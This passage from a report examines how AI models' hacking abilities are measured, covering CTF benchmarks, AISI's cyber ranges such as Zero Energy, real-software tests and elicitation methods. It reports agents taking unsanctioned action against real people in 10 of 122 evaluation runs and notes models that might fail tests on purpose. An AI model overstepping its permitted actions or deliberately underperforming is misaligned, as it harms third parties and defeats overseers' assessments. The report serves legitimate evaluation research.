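The claim of reliability is hard to reconcile with the results. Nine successes in 14 give an exact 95% interval of 35% to 87%, and most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam may have gaps in its basic skills, or its scaffold may have held it back. Reflection used its general-purpose scaffold, Mirror, which it had not tuned for hacking. It acknowledged that a stronger scaffold could raise the scores considerably, but argued that the drop between medium and hard challenges was too steep for this to change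 the overall conclusion. A second run with a better scaffold would have been stronger evidence, especially because anyone who downloads Beam can build one.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category, and it completed none of the longer scenarios. This supports Reflection's view that Beam cannot yet manage a long operation alone, but it does not show how much a better scaffold would help.

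### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Most models have saturated the easy challenges in Reflection's comparison, but Beam has not. Irregular observes that, more broadly, benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and reading unfamiliar code are beginning to saturate.

When a model scores near the top of a test, the result sets a lower limit on its ability but hardly any upper limit. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks. A model with a 61% success rate on such tasks would do the same about 5% of the time, so a perfect record does not rule out a much less reliable model. And because no task in the suite takes longer than 12 hours, the record does not show whether the model would begin to fail at 15 hours or at 150. AISI therefore reported very wide upper error bars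 for the newest models it tested.

A suite gives less warning of dangerous abilities once models solve nearly all of its tasks. After a model scores 98%, the next one can gain at most two points, even if it is far more capable. The suite also can't detect a dangerous ability that requires more skill than its hardest task.

A suite can also be too hard to tell models apart. Until 2025, every model AISI tested scored zero on expert tasks, and a zero did not distinguish a model that was one step short from one that could not begin. Intermediate questions like those in Cybench help, as does a range of difficulties without large gaps. Reflection's set has one expert challenge, so a model's expert score can only be 0% or 100%.

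When a test is saturated, testers can add harder tasks, but these take longer to build and may not stay hard for long, as AISI found with Zero Energy. Testers can also lower the token limit until scores spread out again, which keeps older and newer models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do. Saturated tasks are still useful for testing smaller models, early checkpoints and open-weight models that trail the leaders.

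### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its solutions are in a model's training data or the model can look them up during the test. CTF challenges are especially prone to this because competitors often publish write-ups, which are step-by-step accounts of how they found the flag. A model that has read a write-up can repeat the steps even if it couldn't find a similar flaw in an unfamiliar system.

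The clearest sign that a model has memorized a solution is that it submits the right flag without doing the work that leads to it. More often a tester has to compare scores. If a model does much better on challenges published before its training data ends than on equally difficult later ones, it has probably seen some of the solutions. This comparison is only as good as the difficulty ratings, because the newer challenges may in fact be harder. Testers can avoid that problem by rewriting the same challenge. The builder of the recipe site could turn it into a library catalogue, rename everything in the database, change the flag and move the flaw from the search box to the login form. A person who understood the original would solve the new version just as easily, so a model that drops from eight successes in ten to two was probably relying on memory.

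Keeping tasks private is the most common remedy. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, mainly to prevent misuse, and Reflection argues that memorised solutions can't explain a strong score on Irregular's challenges because they are unpublished. Privacy makes memorisation much less likely, but this protection weakens as the tasks are used. When a tester runs a challenge through a developer's online service, the text passes through the developer's computers, and a vendor that sells the same set to several companies has to trust all of them to keep it out of training. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes or unfair difficulty ratings.

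A tester can instead use flaws that researchers discovered after the model's training ended, or that nobody has published yet, so the model had no write-up to learn from. These tasks are also more realistic than invented ones, because the flaws come from real software. But they don't stay useful for long, because once the software's maker publishes a fix, the next model may train on it. The tester also has to warn the maker, whose users are exposed until the flaw is fixed.

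Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. For a developer deciding whether to tighten its precautions, overestimating a model is less dangerous than underestimating it. Contamination does more harm to comparisons over time, since a newer model may score higher only because more write-ups were online when its developer collected the training data.

### Tidy puzzles and what they are good for

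Even a fresh, private and difficult CTF challenge differs from a real attack. Its designer has planted a flaw and checked that it can be exploited, which guarantees a solution and gives the model reason to keep trying. An attacker probing a company has no such guarantee. A CTF target also usually has no defender watching it, and the flag confirms success immediately. AISI points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. Reflection's set doesn't cover keeping access to a system, discovering new flaws at scale or attacking well-defended targets.

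This objection refutes the claim that a high CTF score proves a model could break into a well-run company. It is weaker against using the tests to compare models, because scoring is automatic, every model faces the same task under the same conditions, and each attempt is fairly cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. One run of Opus 4.6 on a simulated network cost about $85, so for the same money, testers using CTF tasks can cover many more skills and repeat each task more often.

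In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of CTF difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. When AISI switched to the full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The CTF ranking held when the token limit rose twentyfold, which is good reason to trust it, but it does not show how close any of the models is to a dangerous threshold.

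Capture-the-flag tests are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a model scores well, it needs harder and more realistic tests. Weak results on easy, uncontaminated tasks can support an argument that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability, provided it had a good scaffold and a generous budget. The strongest models now solve nearly everything in AISI's suite, so any evidence that they lack this ability has to come from other tests.

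## Cyber ranges and real software as harder tests

An intruder who controls one machine in a company still has to work out what that machine connects to, which other machines a stolen login opens, and where the company keeps the data he wants. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) explains that AISI first adapted public CTF challenges but found them too limited for advanced models, so it began building its own cyber ranges.

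### What a chain of steps adds

Suppose the recipe site belongs to a company, and the administrator's page contains an employee's login instead of a flag. The agent now has to find out where the login works, get into an office computer, gain higher privileges there and reach the server that holds the company's accounts. Several promising routes may lead nowhere. The agent may also find something in the fourth step that it doesn't need until the twentieth, and by then it may have read more output than the model can take in at once. Unless the agent or its scaffold kept a note, it will have to search again.

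A long chain also punishes small weaknesses. If an agent has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and any failure ends the run, its chance of completing the chain is

0.95³² ≈ 19%.

If the agent notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it fails a step only 0.25% of the time, and its chance of completing the chain rises to 0.9975³², or about 92%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent may repeat its mistake. But they show why recovering from errors matters so much in a range, and how a model that solves most single challenges can still fail most of its runs.

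### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Each of AISI's first two ranges contains a sequence of planted vulnerabilities, and the agent starts with access to the network. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. It has been harder for models than "The Last Ones", so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

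In March 2026 AISI reported how seven models had done on these ranges. The oldest was OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, and the newest was Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 of the 32 steps.

Counting steps gives earlier warning than counting completed runs. In the simple calculation above, without second tries, a model that improves from 70% to 85% per step gets through 5.6 steps on average instead of 2.3. Its chance of finishing all 32 is still about one in 180, so ten runs would almost certainly show no completions before or after the improvement. If the model then improves to 95% per step, it will finish about one run in five. Someone who looked only at completions would think the ability had appeared suddenly.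 However, some steps take much longer than others, so a run that reaches step 22 may have done less than half the work.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed only The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, but AISI's later figure is 3 of 10. The table adds exact binomial intervals, calculated as for the CTF attempts.

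| Range | Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These runs prove that the models can complete the ranges, but they are much weaker evidence of how often, and they aren't enough to rank the models reliably. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes on The Last Ones fell at random among the twenty attempts, the later checkpoint would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The improvement on this range could therefore easily be luck. The evidence of improvement is stronger with Cooling Tower included, because no earlier model had completed it.

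AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release. In the simple calculation, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A modest gain late in training could therefore be enough for a model that usually fails a range to complete it more often than not.

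Even a perfect score on The Last Ones would be weak evidence that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. AISI warned after the April test that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that it did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned to build harder ranges to find out.

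### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, was the hardest of these new ranges. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The fictional company divides its accounts and logins among three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for its corporate, management and research sections. According to Help Net Security, its administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

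AISI had not deliberately built in a way to get the research administrator's scrambled password, and it gave the agents no hints. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's review had found no complete path to the objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, the technology journalist Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest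 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give an exact 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100%, and eleven in eleven give 72% to 100%. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would reduce its lower bound to 62%. Both models can therefore solve this network reliably. The runs provide much less evidence about other networks, because AISI used the same network for all of them. If the company had set up its logins or internal traffic differently, the approaches that worked might have failed every time.

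The agents' methods are also evidence of what they can do. In a range with a planted chain, an agent can make considerable progress by recognising familiar flaws. In Zero Energy, the agents formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

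Leaving out a planted route makes failures harder to interpret. With a CTF challenge, the tester knows that a solution exists. If every model had failed Zero Energy, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The two Astra models succeeded, which showed that the range was solvable and that the test setup worked well enough for a better model. This makes Sol's failure more informative, but Sol might still have succeeded with more tokens or a scaffold that suited it better. If Sol had twelve attempts and failed them all, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, the one-sided 95% upper bound.

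### How far Zero Energy resembles a real company

Endpoint protection ran automatically, but there was no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords. The range therefore did not test whether the agents could avoid or outpace human defenders. A competent team would have had about five hours to stop even the fastest run. But the agents had no reason to be stealthy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how easy they would be to catch if they tried to hide.

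AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets away from other software on the same computer. Its absence could have mattered because the test's objective was a password, though that depends on the route the agents took. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so the agents may have faced flaws that a company with up-to-date systems would have fixed.

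The most serious departure from the plan was a mistake in the setup of the range's router. AISI had meant the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the mistake let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI called this "assumed compromise", testers' term for exercises that begin with the attacker already inside. The agents still had no login and had to carry out the rest of the attack themselves.

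The range therefore does not measure the first stage, getting in. The later stages are still worth measuring separately, because real attackers may get inside by deceiving an employee or buying access from another criminal. Real companies also misconfigure their routers, and an agent that exploits such a mistake shows a useful skill. But AISI cannot claim that the agents would have compromised the network it designed, because they attacked a weaker one. AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

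Other differences could have made the task easier or harder. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for logins and security. It had no real users for an agent to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in large companies and often give attackers an easy way in. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. They also only had to recover one administrator's password, which does not show that they could steal particular documents or keep their access for months.

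Finally, both Astra models ran with their safeguards disabled, whereas a customer would have to get past refusals and monitoring.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned in the agency's companion post that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the state of security that the NCSC commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh's view is reasonable, but it rests on the NCSC's knowledge of British companies as well as on the test, and the agents would still need a way into those networks.

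### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Engadget reports that, despite these caveats, AISI treats its findings as the models' minimum capabilities. The institute did not try everything that might have improved their performance, such as a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent. It also did not measure how much the models would add to a human attacker's abilities. AISI thought the new kinds of behaviour it saw pointed to abilities beyond those the range required. Because the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, the range could not show where they would begin to fail.

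Success in Zero Energy is a floor only for what the models can do in a similar network, with the same protections missing and the same starting position. They could do worse against a real company, where a security team might stop them every time. To learn what happens when somebody is watching, AISI would have to add defenders rather than give the models more tokens. In May 2026, AISI said it was developing ranges with active defences.

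### Tests on real software

AISI designed the layout of Zero Energy, and with it many of the weaknesses an agent could find. A tester can give up more of that control by using products that people already rely on. The simplest method is to let a model search current software for unknown flaws. A confirmed discovery is strong evidence of ability, but as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues, it does not show that the model can carry out an attack. The faulty code may not run in a normal installation, or an outsider may be unable to reach it. Results are also hard to compare because they depend on the program chosen, the timing of the search and luck.

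FrontierCyber is Irregular's attempt to keep the real systems while fixing the conditions. Irregular describes the suite as large and still growing, with targets that include phones, routers, databases and widely used programs. For each challenge, Irregular defines:

- the environment, meaning the system itself with its normal defences
- the objective, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a restart
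- the configuration, which covers the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget

Irregular hides a flag that becomes available only when the agent reaches the objective, so a computer can confirm success even though Irregular doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route. Every run starts from the same state, which for physical devices requires racks of equipment and a reliable way to reset them.

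The difficulty of such a challenge is hard to know in advance because there is no intended solution to rate. Irregular instead predicts it from features such as how closely other researchers have examined the code, how strong the protections are and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands. After the runs, experts and automated tools check the predictions against what the models did.

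This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a model solves a challenge predicted to be Hard, either the model is strong or the prediction was wrong, and a tester could use the success to justify moving the challenge to a lower band. Irregular tries to avoid this by judging the techniques the model used and by drawing conclusions from the whole suite. A large suite makes individual errors matter less, but it would not correct a consistent error, for instance if Irregular overestimated the difficulty of every phone challenge.

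Irregular looks for partial progress to learn more from failures. For example, a web browser on a phone has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name and starts the model with access only to the browser. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably crossed a security boundary and may have found a real flaw, even if it never reached the objective. This helps distinguish a model that stopped one step short from one that made no progress. Even with this evidence, no one knows whether an unsolved challenge in an open-ended test has a solution.

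Challenges on real software go out of date as makers fix flaws and researchers publish them. Irregular therefore records a "snapshot" of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules, and compares models only when they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. It rejects a comparison between a June run and a September run, even on an identical snapshot, because the challenges may have become easier as knowledge spread.

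This is a considerable drawback for anyone who wants to follow progress over several years. The tester has to rerun the older models alongside each new one, and a developer may already have withdrawn them. Even then, the newer model may have an unfair advantage if its training data includes flaws that became public after the older model's training ended. The Last Ones is much less realistic, but AISI can keep it private and give every model the same network for as long as the range remains useful.

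When a model succeeds against current software, it also produces a working attack on something people use. Anyone who obtained the records of the run could copy the attack, so the records need protection until the maker fixes the flaw that Irregular reports. A planted flaw in an invented company carries much less of this risk. Unlike tests on invented targets, however, tests on real software can lead to fixes that protect its users from other attackers who might have found the same flaw.

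Evaluators can test agents on real software without giving them access to real victims. Irregular hosts its own copies of the systems and controls their network connections. AISI kept Zero Energy offline and separately monitored what the agents did, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI had good reason to be careful. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that in an earlier evaluation with open internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

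### Scenarios based on real attacks

FrontierCyber mostly measures whether a model can find a way into a difficult system. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which the company describes as a working draft, focuses on how well a model runs a longer operation. Its designers study real incidents and note the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced. They turn these notes into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before taking each one. Then they build a new environment around the tree, so a model cannot succeed by remembering the original incident.

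The tests come in three sizes. A task-level test covers a single skill, a path-level test follows one branch of the tree through several steps, and a campaign-level test covers the whole operation, with several possible routes and incomplete information. Comparing results across the three can show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but cannot use it at the right moment. Reflection's Beam, for instance, solved roughly half of Irregular's individual tasks and none of the longer scenarios.

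Some scenarios include simulated employees with different jobs and levels of caution, and the model has to persuade them over several messages without contradicting itself. In others, it has to pick out login details from a recorded meeting or work around monitoring software that responds to its actions. These elements partly fill a gap in Google DeepMind's test set, whose representative challenges involved no deception. They also add a source of error, because the score will overstate the danger if the simulated employees are more gullible than real ones and understate it if they are more suspicious. Irregular based the simulated employees' decisions on behaviour observed in security research, but acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the people and defences in a working company.

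The scenarios are easier to repeat than tests on changing software because Irregular controls the whole environment and keeps it private. As with other private tests, outsiders cannot check them. Irregular also says that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that the benchmark does not fully cover several agents working together. A low score could therefore understate what an attacker might achieve by dividing the operation among many copies of a model.

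Irregular also wants to learn whether a model could guide a person with little experience through a whole attack. A model that completes an attack by itself could probably guide a beginner through one, because it can plan the operation and correct its own mistakes. A model's failure to complete an attack is much weaker evidence that it couldn't guide a beginner, because even a beginner could do some of the steps where the model gets stuck, such as telephoning an employee.

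## Drawing out what a model can do

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Beam might both have solved more challenges with better scaffolds. Testers try to find out through elicitation, which means changing the instructions, tools and software around the model, and sometimes training it a little further. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

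For hacking, some of the clearest evidence comes from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI models can do as attackers. They spent several weeks improving an agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of easy hacking challenges, and their best agent solved 81 of 85. They then changed one feature at a time to see how each affected the number of challenges solved.

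### The parts of elicitation

Testers begin with a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal ends the attempt before the model has shown any skill. If no such version is available, they can try to get around the safeguards. Outright refusals are easy to find in the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and every output it received. In a less obvious refusal, the model may explain how someone could attack the recipe site, advise the owner to fix the search box, and stop without running a command. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faulty tool use among the problems that staff found in 6,390 transcripts.

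The agent also needs working tools. Turtayev and colleagues installed the programs that the model had tried to use, and without these additions the agent solved 78 challenges instead of 81. It also solved 78 when each command had to finish within ten seconds instead of five minutes. These problems leave obvious traces in a transcript, such as "command not found" errors, commands cut off before they finish, and long attempts by the model to write its own replacement for a standard program.

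Changing how the scaffold read the model's commands made a bigger difference. The original InterCode scaffold picked commands out of ordinary text, while the improved one used a GPT-4o feature that puts replies into a fixed format. With the old method, the agent solved eight fewer challenges, a larger drop than from any other change except replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, which lowered the total by ten. The improved agent also wrote down a short thought before each command, a method called ReAct. The researchers considered this their most important improvement, although they did not test the finished agent without it. Adding a separate planning step let the agent solve three more challenges. A more elaborate scaffold, which tried five possible commands at each step and kept the two most promising, did no better. If the right command or flag appears in the model's text but is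 never executed or submitted, the scaffold is probably at fault.

Good instructions tell the model its goal and how to use the scaffold. CTF challenges often give only a cryptic hint, so Turtayev and colleagues had the agent list the available files before it made a plan. Testers can also put a worked example in the prompt, as long as it does not give away a challenge in the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends trying several wordings of a question to check that the result does not depend on one phrasing. With poor instructions, the agent may attack the wrong machine, wait for a person to reply or submit the flag in the wrong format.

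Memory matters more as runs get longer. The original InterCode agent could see only its last five commands and 500 characters of each output. On the recipe site, that limit could cut off the list of users before the administrator's password. Turtayev and colleagues kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per output, but did not measure the effect of this change alone. An agent working for many hours cannot keep its whole history in context, so its scaffold has to summarise old output or let the agent store notes in a file. A summary such as "found several logins" is useless without the passwords. An agent with poor memory repeats scans and retries approaches it had ruled out.

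Repeated tries help when a model makes a bad first move and never recovers. With the original agent, ten tries per challenge instead of one raised GPT-4's total from 40 to 53 and GPT-4o's from 26 to 43. In transcripts of this kind of failure, runs of the same challenge differ widely, and some come close to the flag. Testers also have to decide what counts as one try. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), which uses InterCode-CTF to study memory management in small models, lets an agent continue after a wrong flag and submit another. A stricter tester would end the try at the first wrong flag.

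Finally, testers can train the model further on similar tasks, which is called fine-tuning. A model may need this if it repeats a bad habit across unrelated challenges despite clear instructions, such as handing the work back to the user halfway through. Turtayev and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their agent might have improved further. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, which makes the results hard to interpret. A few dozen examples that stop a model from quitting early probably bring out skill it already had, while thousands of worked attacks may add skill. This distinction hardly affects the risk from an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can do either kind of training. A model that fails on purpose is a separate problem that better tools will not fix.

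### From 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (2023) built the benchmark from 100 challenges on picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. That September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent that could operate interactive programs. In December, Turtayev and colleagues reported solving 81 of 85 with a simpler agent that had no interactive tools.

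These percentages come from different sets of challenges. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges that required unavailable internet resources, depended on images or had an outdated answer. If the remaining 85 include all 72 that EnIGMA solved, its score on that set would be 85%, and the last improvement would be about ten points instead of 23.

The results also come from different models. Turtayev and colleagues ran several models with the original agent, which allows a fairer comparison:

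| Agent | Model | Tries per challenge | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o as the only model, the score rose from 26 to 79, so most of that improvement came from the agent. Newer models contributed much less. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 in the original agent, and using o1-preview to plan added only two challenges to the final score. But Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini 1.0 in their improved agent, so their experiment cannot show how much of DeepMind's 29% was due to the model and how much to the scaffold.

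Repeated tries alone would not have revealed what GPT-4o could do. With the same 26-in-85 chance on every challenge, it would have solved about 97% of them in ten independent tries. It solved half, so bad luck does not explain most of its failures. After ten failures on each of the other 42 challenges, a tester could have calculated that the true success rate on any one of them was probably below 26%. But that limit applied only to GPT-4o in the original agent, and the same model solved at least 36 of those 42 with the improved agent and only five tries.

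Contamination could account for part of the 95%. On one challenge, the agent used a website address that belonged to a different challenge and found that challenge's flag, which suggests that the model had seen some of the benchmark during training. Turtayev and colleagues also asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, and it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which the researchers thought might mean the challenges were easy. Without those nine, the best agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, or 95%. This check can detect memorised flags but not memorised methods. Still, GPT-4o had the same training data in both agents, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain its rise from 26 to 79.

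*Gemini* (2023), Google's account of its first Gemini models, reported that the strongest could solve various entry-level hacking challenges, but that all of them struggled when a challenge needed longer exploration and planning. The later scores do not overturn the finding about longer challenges. The improved Palisade agent solved many InterCode-CTF challenges in one or two turns, so its score provides little evidence about long attacks.

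Other testers have raised low scores by changing the agent. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark had reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers exploit, and 24% on more advanced ones. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, raised these rates to 100% and 76% with a better agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to find stronger hacking abilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

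### Paying outsiders to find more

A testing team may settle on one scaffold and miss a better one. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried to avoid this by letting outside teams compete to get the best performance from AI models. In March 2025, Palisade arranged for AI agents to compete alongside human teams in two hacking competitions run with Hack The Box.

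In the first competition, AI vs. Humans, 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which agents could complete without contacting other machines. The prize pool was $7,500. The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges, which were more varied. Almost 4,000 of its 8,129 registered human teams solved at least one. Teams solving the same number of challenges were ranked by speed.

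| Agent | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | did not enter | |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | did not enter | |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | did not enter | |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | did not enter | |
| Palisade, ReAct&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
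| Palisade, Aider | did not enter | | 3 | 2,953 |

The best agent finished in the top 5% of registered teams in the first competition and roughly the top 10% in the second. Counting only teams that solved at least one challenge, it finished in the top 13% and top 21% in the two competitions. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse results that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour.

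Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition so that ReAct&Plan, the agent from its InterCode-CTF work, would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four others solved 19 each. Because of such surprises, Petrov and Volkov argue that agencies and developers should pay "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting a model to do better than it did in their own tests. Bounties bring in people with different ideas, and existing competitions supply new challenges and human scores for comparison.

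The first competition is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one of the four agents that solved 19 challenges was Palisade's own, an ordinary copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with instructions for CTF challenges. A testing team could therefore have found the higher score by trying a second scaffold itself. The second competition is stronger evidence, because the outside agent CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. Someone who saw only Palisade's results could have mistaken this fault for a limit of the models. But the fault does not explain the whole difference, since about 20 challenges needed no external machine and Palisade's best agent solved only five challenges in total.

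The $7,500 also understates what such a test costs. CAI's developers had put about 500 hours into their agent, so even the whole prize would have paid them only $15 an hour, and they presumably had other reasons to build it. Palisade invited nine companies that develop hacking AI, and none accepted, although CAI's team approached the organisers without an invitation. Only CAI and Palisade entered agents in Cyber Apocalypse. A larger prize might attract more teams, but most could test a model before release only if its developer gave them early access. A developer could give a few vetted teams that access and pay them for every task on which they beat its own testers. This would fit the role described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which outside assessors use different methods to check a developer's safety claims.

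Public competitions have since become less useful for measuring the best models. In 2025 they could still show how a model compared with human competitors. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reported that Claude often finished in the top 25% but trailed the best human teams on the hardest challenges. More recently, Debono complained in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that organisers can spend months on a challenge that a new model then solves at the first attempt. His security company, OtterSec, has put up $100,000 to help competitions find formats that still work. Elicitation bounties would now need harder targets, such as cyber ranges.

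### AISI's protocol

Outsiders can show that a test missed something, but testers also need a systematic way to improve their own agents. Under AISI's protocol, researchers choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They look for gross failures and fix them, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both the changes that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones.

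A tester who improves an agent by studying its failures can end up fitting it to the test. After watching several failed attacks on the recipe site, she might add "always try the search box first" to the instructions. The agent would find the flag more often without getting better at attacking other websites. AISI therefore tunes agents on one set of tasks and scores them on another. Suppose she tunes on 40 challenges and sets aside 20 for scoring. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70% on the 40 but only from 30% to 40% on the 20, most of the improvement is specific to the challenges she studied.

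She also has to keep near-copies of a challenge on the same side of the split. InterCode-CTF, for example, contains two identical tasks, and separating them would give the agent practice on a task that later counts towards its score. Turtayev and colleagues tuned and scored their agent on the same benchmark, so its 95% score may overstate how well the agent would do on new challenges of similar difficulty.

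Readers also need to know how much work testers put into getting a score. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI, advises testers to record every change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance is mainly about simpler automated tests, but according to the paper, much of it applies to agents too. For hacking tests, the record should also include the hours testers worked. If they spent two days tuning an agent for last year's model and two weeks tuning one for this year's, part of the difference in scores is due to the extra tuning.

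Testers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same scaffold, but that scaffold may suit one model better than another. The International Network advises testers to score all answers the same way, but to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. Testers who want both a fair comparison and a good estimate of each model's maximum ability can report two scores, one with a standard scaffold and one with a scaffold tuned for the model.

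Even careful elicitation leaves some doubt about the most a model can do. AISI wrote in October 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. It also had low confidence that its quickest tests, which take a few days, captured a model's most advanced abilities. When those tests suggested a significant advance, AISI tested more thoroughly, including with manual elicitation adapted to the particular model.

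### Does heavy elicitation exaggerate the danger?

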